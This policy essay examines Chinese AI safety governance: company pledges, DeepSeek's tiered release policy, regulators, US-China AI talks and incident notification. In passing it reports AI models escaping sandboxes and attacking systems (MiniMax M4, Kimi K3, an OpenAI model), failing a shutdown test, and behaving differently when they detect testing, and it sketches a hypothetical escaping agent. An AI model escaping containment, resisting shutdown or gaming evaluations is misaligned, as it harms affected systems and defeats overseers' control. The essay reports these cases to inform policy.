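Seventeen companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, signed safety commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. An update in July 2025 added a pledge to assess the misuse of AI "in frontier fields", and five more companies joined. The pledges contain little that an outsider could check. Only three of the 13 Chinese developers surveyed by Concordia AI had published the results of risk evaluations.

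Chinese companies have also broken more specific promises. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, but Zhang and colleagues report that none had done so by December 2025. Eight of the 20 companies that signed in Seoul had not kept the promise, including some from outside China.

In August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights, citing safety. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) believed that no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified a delay on safety grounds before. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the model had found vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and other widely used software, and Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects for bugs.

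The weights became public in October. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not then control how people modified the model. The delay was still worthwhile, because software maintainers can use a couple of months to fix bugs. It would help much less against biological weapons, because there is no equivalent fix.

MiniMax went further in December with its M4 model, which had chained vulnerabilities in tests to escape its sandbox and attack the company's own systems. The company restricted some capabilities in the public version and said it would offer them separately to a small number of Chinese research institutions (Ma, 2026, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*).

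DeepSeek published the most detailed policy, on 3 December 2026. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The company will approve online services and open weights separately, and will test any model meant for open release without the guardrails of its online service, since those do not travel with the weights. It sorts models into three tiers for each kind of risk, which 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes:

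| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open-weight model, but below the frontier | Further analysis against red lines, strict safeguards, ethics committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | As for L2, plus a recorded safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line |

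Comparing a model with those already available makes some sense, because releasing a model weaker than those people can already download adds little danger. But if a competitor released the weights of a more dangerous model, DeepSeek's next model could fall into a lower tier without being any safer. DeepSeek also judges its own safety margin and records it internally. The committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from teams such as safety, law and product, and invites outside experts when it considers this necessary.

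DeepSeek calls this body an AI science and technology ethics committee, which closely matches the type of committee the April measures require. If it is the same committee, DeepSeek has given a legally required body a task that the law does not spell out. Other developers could do the same, and MIIT could later make the task compulsory.

Companies can also weaken their voluntary policies. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in 2023. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing the difficulty of acting alone. DeepSeek faces the same pressure from competitors.

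### Proposals for acting before a disaster

Zhang and colleagues would solve this by making such policies a condition of filing. A company would have to state in advance which capabilities it considers dangerous, how it will test for them and what it will do if a model has them. It would submit the policy with the documents it already files, and tests for catastrophic risks, such as those of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, would be added to the existing assessment of 31 risks. China would not need a new regulator, and officials would not have to agree on how soon a catastrophe might happen.

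However, leading Chinese legal scholars and staff from Alibaba and DeepSeek wrote in a 2025 *Science* article that China's rules exempt research and the open-sourcing of models. A developer that only published model weights could therefore avoid a test tied to filing. In the same article, they called for "a more cautious approach" to frontier models.

Two legal scholars at Tongji University, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, suggest closing the gap with a permanent centre for assessing the risks of open-source AI. It would grade models by their capability and how far they could spread, and give the highest grade to those that would pose a serious threat if used maliciously. Unlike DeepSeek's tiers, these grades would not have to fall when a competitor released a more dangerous model.

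Zhou Hui's proposed emergency powers go further. They would let the State Council suspend specific high-risk AI technologies after a single alarming result, without waiting for a pattern of failures. Zhou's group has since proposed that developers also monitor for and prevent catastrophic loss of control. The two ideas depend on each other, because the government needs test results to know when to use its powers. Geopolitechs observed in 2025 that academic debate seemed to have little influence on policy, so neither idea is close to becoming law. If either did become law, speed would matter, because an order to suspend an open-weight model would be far more effective just before its release than just after.

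## What the process means for international safety talks

China and the United States have agreed to discuss AI risks and to warn each other about serious incidents. Neither promise yet requires developers to do anything. An agreement with Beijing binds a company like DeepSeek only after a Chinese body writes it into a rule or a filing requirement, so China's rulemaking process limits what foreign negotiators can achieve.

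### Official talks since 2024

The first official talks on AI between the United States and China took place in Geneva in May 2024. Diplomats led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from technical ministries. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions, and there was no second round. That November, however, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

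President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 restarted the diplomatic process. The two leaders agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first session came in September, during trade talks in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system at those talks. Chip export controls stayed off the agenda.

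Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists a China-U.S. AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, another exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

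The US and Chinese governments used different names for what they had agreed to discuss. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House text refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference is probably harmless for now, but if "SI incidents" were read literally to mean only those involving superintelligence, there would be no incidents to report.

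The leaders also wanted different things. Xi spoke in Washington of keeping AI under human control, while Trump had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Bessent sounded more ambitious on 10 November, when he said he expected the two sides to share testing methods and set up a direct channel for alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

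Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump rejected worldwide rules on AI, which he thought could hold the technology back. He also called for cooperation on superintelligence, but EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails", but the Chinese account does not confirm it.

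It is unclear whether the separate November session took place. On 24 November, Caixin still described it as scheduled for that month. The leaders are expected to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

### Who can speak for China

Most of the officials who negotiate for China don't write its AI rules. The commerce ministry said the first session of the China-US AI dialogue took place under the economic and trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). According to a commentary from Fudan University, using the trade teams is practical because they meet often and have a stable channel. But a trade negotiator can't sign a CAC measure, and may know little about how a model escapes a test.

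| Body | Part in international contacts | What it can do at home |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign ministry | Announces summit results, represents China at the UN | Negotiate agreements, but not regulate AI developers |
| Commerce ministry | Takes part in the trade mechanism | Control technology exports, with the science ministry |
| CAC | Organises the World Internet Conference | Issue binding measures, run filing |
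| MIIT | Represents China at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Issue binding measures, run ethics reviews and industry tests |
| Standardization Administration | Represents China in ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies | Issue national standards |
| TC260 | Publishes its frameworks in English | Draft standards, publish guides |
| CnAISDA | Meets foreign AI safety institutes and experts | Advise |

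The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and MIIT's think tank CAICT. Chinese experts launched it in February 2025, around the international AI summit in Paris, as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Britain's institute is part of the government and tests models itself. CnAISDA's members can explain Chinese research and run joint tests, but the association is not a regulator and cannot order a company to submit a model.

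CnAISDA has an informal way to influence the rules, because people from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT help lead TC260's AI safety working group. An idea that foreign scientists discuss with CnAISDA's members can therefore reach a Chinese standards draft without going through diplomats. However, the foreign side cannot insist that the working group adopt the idea, and might not learn why if the group drops it.

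The CAC is best placed to make an agreement binding on developers, since it can issue measures and change what its examiners ask during filing. But its measures need a basis in a law or an act of the State Council, and other ministries often have to sign them. A promise by the trade team would probably need backing from the State Council or the Party leadership before the CAC acted on it. Foreign negotiators should therefore ask for the CAC to join the talks and say which instrument it intends to use.

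### What committees make easier

Technical committees are good at producing tests, categories and definitions, which an early safety dialogue also needs. 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, spoke to people involved in the November AI talks between China and the US. Its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reported that the two sides might first discuss how to classify and grade risks, including what counts as a "major risk" or a serious loss of control.

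TC260's framework already includes a grading scheme, which depends largely on how people use a system, while American developers tend to set thresholds for particular dangerous capabilities. Without either government changing a law, a joint technical group could work through cases where the two approaches give different results.

Shared tests would be useful because small differences in method change the result. In Concordia AI's shutdown test of a DeepSeek model, for example, the failure rate was more than three times as high without the provider's guardrails as with them. Two governments could both report honestly on the same model and still disagree that widely. A common protocol would have to settle these points:

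- whether the guardrails are on;
- what tools and permissions the model has;
- how many runs the tester makes;
- whether an attempt counts, or only a success.

Regulators on both sides would not need to exchange test questions, which they have reason to keep private because a developer could train a model on them. For weapons-related tests, even a detailed description could reveal dangerous knowledge, so cooperation on those may have to be limited to general methods.

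China and the United States also both have officials who review models before release. China does this through filing, and the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* describes an American review that is nominally voluntary. The officials look for different things but face some of the same practical problems, such as models that behave differently when they detect a test.

Chinese and foreign experts can already talk to each other inside the committee, because foreign companies such as Microsoft belong to its AI safety working group. But those companies represent their own interests and can't negotiate for the US government.

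### What they make harder

A standards committee cannot impose a limit that the leadership has not approved. If the two countries agreed not to release models above some level of cyber capability, TC260 could define the level and write the test, but another body would have to forbid the release. Under current rules, it is unclear who would do that for a company that only publishes weights, since leading Chinese scholars read the rules as exempting open-sourcing.

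Verification is also a problem, because a foreign government cannot tell from a filing number whether a model passed any test for dangerous capabilities. Filing relies on the company's self-assessment and on examiners whose questions are secret. Open weights partly solve this, since anyone can download a Chinese open model and test it, as foreign institutes already do. But these tests come only after release, when it is too late to keep the weights private. Chinese testers have less access to American models, most of which are closed and many of which are not offered in China.

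Provisional rules are also a poor basis for fixed commitments. For example, TC260's 2024 warning to providers about long-term risks was left out of the later national standard. If another government had accepted that warning as China's side of a bargain, it would have lost what it bargained for. TC260 had never promised to keep the warning, and it revises its texts routinely.

American commitments are no more permanent, as Trump's cancellation of Biden's executive order on AI showed. The two governments could address this by fixing the duty in a political agreement, such as "notify us of a serious incident", and leaving the definitions to a technical annex that experts update every year as the technology changes. This would suit the Chinese process well, provided that neither side could make the duty meaningless by rewriting the annex without the other's agreement.

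### How an incident report would reach Chinese companies

Incident notification is the most concrete promise so far, but also the least finished. Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about its own models, but neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

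Suppose that an agent being tested by a company in Beijing breaks out of its test environment and enters the servers of an American business. Under the rules China has now, the report would travel roughly like this:

1. **The company recognises an incident.** None of the incident types in TC260's emergency guide quite describes an AI system that attacks somebody else.
2. **It tells the authorities.** The Cybersecurity Law already requires network operators to report cybersecurity incidents. CAC measures in force since November 2025 generally give a company four hours to tell its provincial cyberspace office about a fairly serious one. The office has another hour to pass a major one to the national CAC.
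3. **Officials grade it.** The grades depend on damage, such as how many people's data leak or how much money is lost. An agent that got out and did little harm might fall below the reporting threshold, however alarming its behaviour.
4. **Somebody tells Washington.** This could be the CAC, the foreign ministry or the trade team. The company should not assume that it may do so itself, because a 2021 rule restricts giving foreigners details of undisclosed software vulnerabilities, and the agent may have used one to escape.
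5. **The Americans ask for more.** They would want logs and probably the model version. Under the Data Security Law, the company would need official approval to give data stored in China to a foreign law enforcement agency.

In the best case, the national regulator knows within about five hours of the company's discovery. The slow part comes afterwards, when several agencies must decide what they may tell a rival. A named office with standing permission to send a short first notice would help more than a shorter deadline for companies. The notice could say which model was involved, whether it was still active, and whether its weights were already public. It could leave out the vulnerability itself until both sides had agreed how to handle it.

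The definition of an incident also needs work. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, which is much slower than the Chinese deadline. But its definition is more relevant because it includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, even before anyone is hurt. A state senator from California told 玉渊谭天 that the state could try cooperating with China before the federal government did, which would be an American version of a local pilot.

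China could write an agreed category into its rules in several ways. Earlier cases give an idea of how long each might take:

| Instrument | Effect on companies | Earlier case | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC260 practice guide | Advice | Guide to the OpenClaw agent, 2026 | About two months from first warning to draft |
| CAC measures | Binding | Generative AI and AI companions | Four to seven months from draft to effect |
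| Recommended standard | Officials consult it during filing | GB/T 45654 | About two years from first draft to effect |
| Mandatory standard | Binding | Labelling AI-made content | About two years from practice guide to effect |

The quickest sensible approach would be for TC260 to add the new category to its guide and for the CAC to amend its incident reporting measures so that escapes count as incidents even when the damage is small. The mandatory standard on agents could later specify what logs a company must keep. None of this would require a national AI law or a local pilot, although a drill with a few companies and one provincial office would show where reports get stuck.

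The channel may also have to cover military mistakes involving AI. In a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, Wang Zhiyuan links the channel to a CNN report that the American military nearly boarded a Chinese cargo ship after a chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear parts to Iran. Neither government has confirmed the link. AI developers would not know about such a mistake, so rules for AI companies would not reveal it. Armed forces would have to report it, possibly through the separate military arrangements that the two sides are negotiating.

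### Standards bodies and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Beijing wants the UN, rather than its bilateral dialogue with the United States, to be the main channel for AI governance. The foreign ministry said this in September when asked whether the dialogue would be enough, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China's global action plan of July 2025 also backs standards work in ISO, IEC and the ITU, and in Shanghai in July 2026 Xi called for common technical standards.

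Foreign ideas can enter Chinese rules through international standards, without a treaty. China's Standardization Law encourages the adoption of international standards that suit the country's conditions. China adopted ISO/IEC 42001, on how organisations manage AI, as the recommended national standard GB/T 45081. The American national standards institute runs the secretariat of the ISO/IEC committee on AI, so Chinese and American experts can work on a text there even when their governments are not talking.

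Chinese companies also propose standards internationally. They have been active in the ITU for years, including on facial recognition, and critics worry that developing countries will adopt the resulting standards along with Chinese assumptions about surveillance. A similar concern could arise if China proposed its generative AI standard abroad, because the standard's tests give so much weight to "socialist core values". Other countries would find the clauses on agents' permissions, logs and emergency stops much easier to accept. However, international committees are slow. ISO normally allows about three years for a standard, and a developer may replace its model many times in that period.

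China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at its AI conference in July 2025, with Shanghai as the planned headquarters. At the same conference a year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). An organisation with members like these could spread training, affordable models and common safety tests to countries that have little say in talks between Washington and Beijing. It would do less about the most dangerous models, because nearly all the companies that build them are in the United States and China. Its tests might still matter to those companies if member countries bought only models that passed them.

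### Export controls as a safety measure

In October 2026, China proposed export controls that would cover tools for cyberattacks. The proposal shows how quickly a binding limit can appear when officials see a capability as a national security asset. The commerce ministry helped write the controls and also takes part in the trade mechanism that hosted the first AI dialogue. Export controls are therefore one subject on which the Chinese side can make an offer and carry it out itself.

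The rules could also get in the way of safety work. A laboratory that wants to compare cyber tests with a foreign institute may need to share attack tools, which might require a licence. An exception in the final rules for safety testing between approved institutions would be a better sign of interest in cooperation than another statement about human control.

Washington's own chip controls create a similar tension. The AI talks in September excluded chips, which made it easier to discuss incidents. But new American curbs on AI chips came just before the Shenzhen summit, and analysts told CNA (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026) that the curbs would test the détente. Chinese developers say a shortage of computing power leaves them less for safety tests, and Beijing could use this argument if it wanted to link chip controls to AI safety.

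### Sceptics and optimists

Sceptics can point out that recent engagement has produced little except frustration, as Dylan Welch of the German Marshall Fund, who supports the talks, concedes. China has cut off or ignored channels when relations were bad. It suspended several dialogues after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, and its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023. An AI hotline would be needed most in such a crisis, when each side might also suspect that an "accident" was an attack.

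Incentives are a deeper problem. In *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (ABC News, 2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. A country that reports an incident shows its rival what its models can do and where its defences failed. Since Trump rejects global rules, Xi can also call for human control without giving up much, knowing that the United States is unlikely to ask him to accept a binding limit in return.

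Optimists argue that the United States and China can benefit from safety talks without trusting each other. Models from both countries have now broken out of tests, including OpenAI's at Hugging Face and Moonshot's Kimi K3, so each government would gain from an early warning. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before they face an emergency. Even a routine monthly call would establish whom to contact and what each side means by the terms it uses.

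Optimists can also point to how China makes its rules. Regulators there have moved fastest after failures they could see, as with OpenClaw and AI companions, and slowest on dangers with no public cases. 玉渊谭天 says that without a notification system, nobody can build up a record of cases or learn how the risks develop. A shared record of escapes and near misses would give TC260 and the CAC the kind of evidence they already respond to, including evidence from American laboratories that they could not collect themselves.

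This seems the best reason to work on incident reports first, even though they don't restrict anyone. The reason is weaker for biological weapons, because neither side will want to describe a near miss in detail. The governments would have to agree on duties for those risks in advance. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, proposes that the dialogue turn next to what developers must do before they release a system. China could start by adding a few tests for dangerous capabilities to its filing process, and the United States by making its own review compulsory. Neither government brought a domestic rule of this kind to Shenzhen, and each would then have one to show the other.
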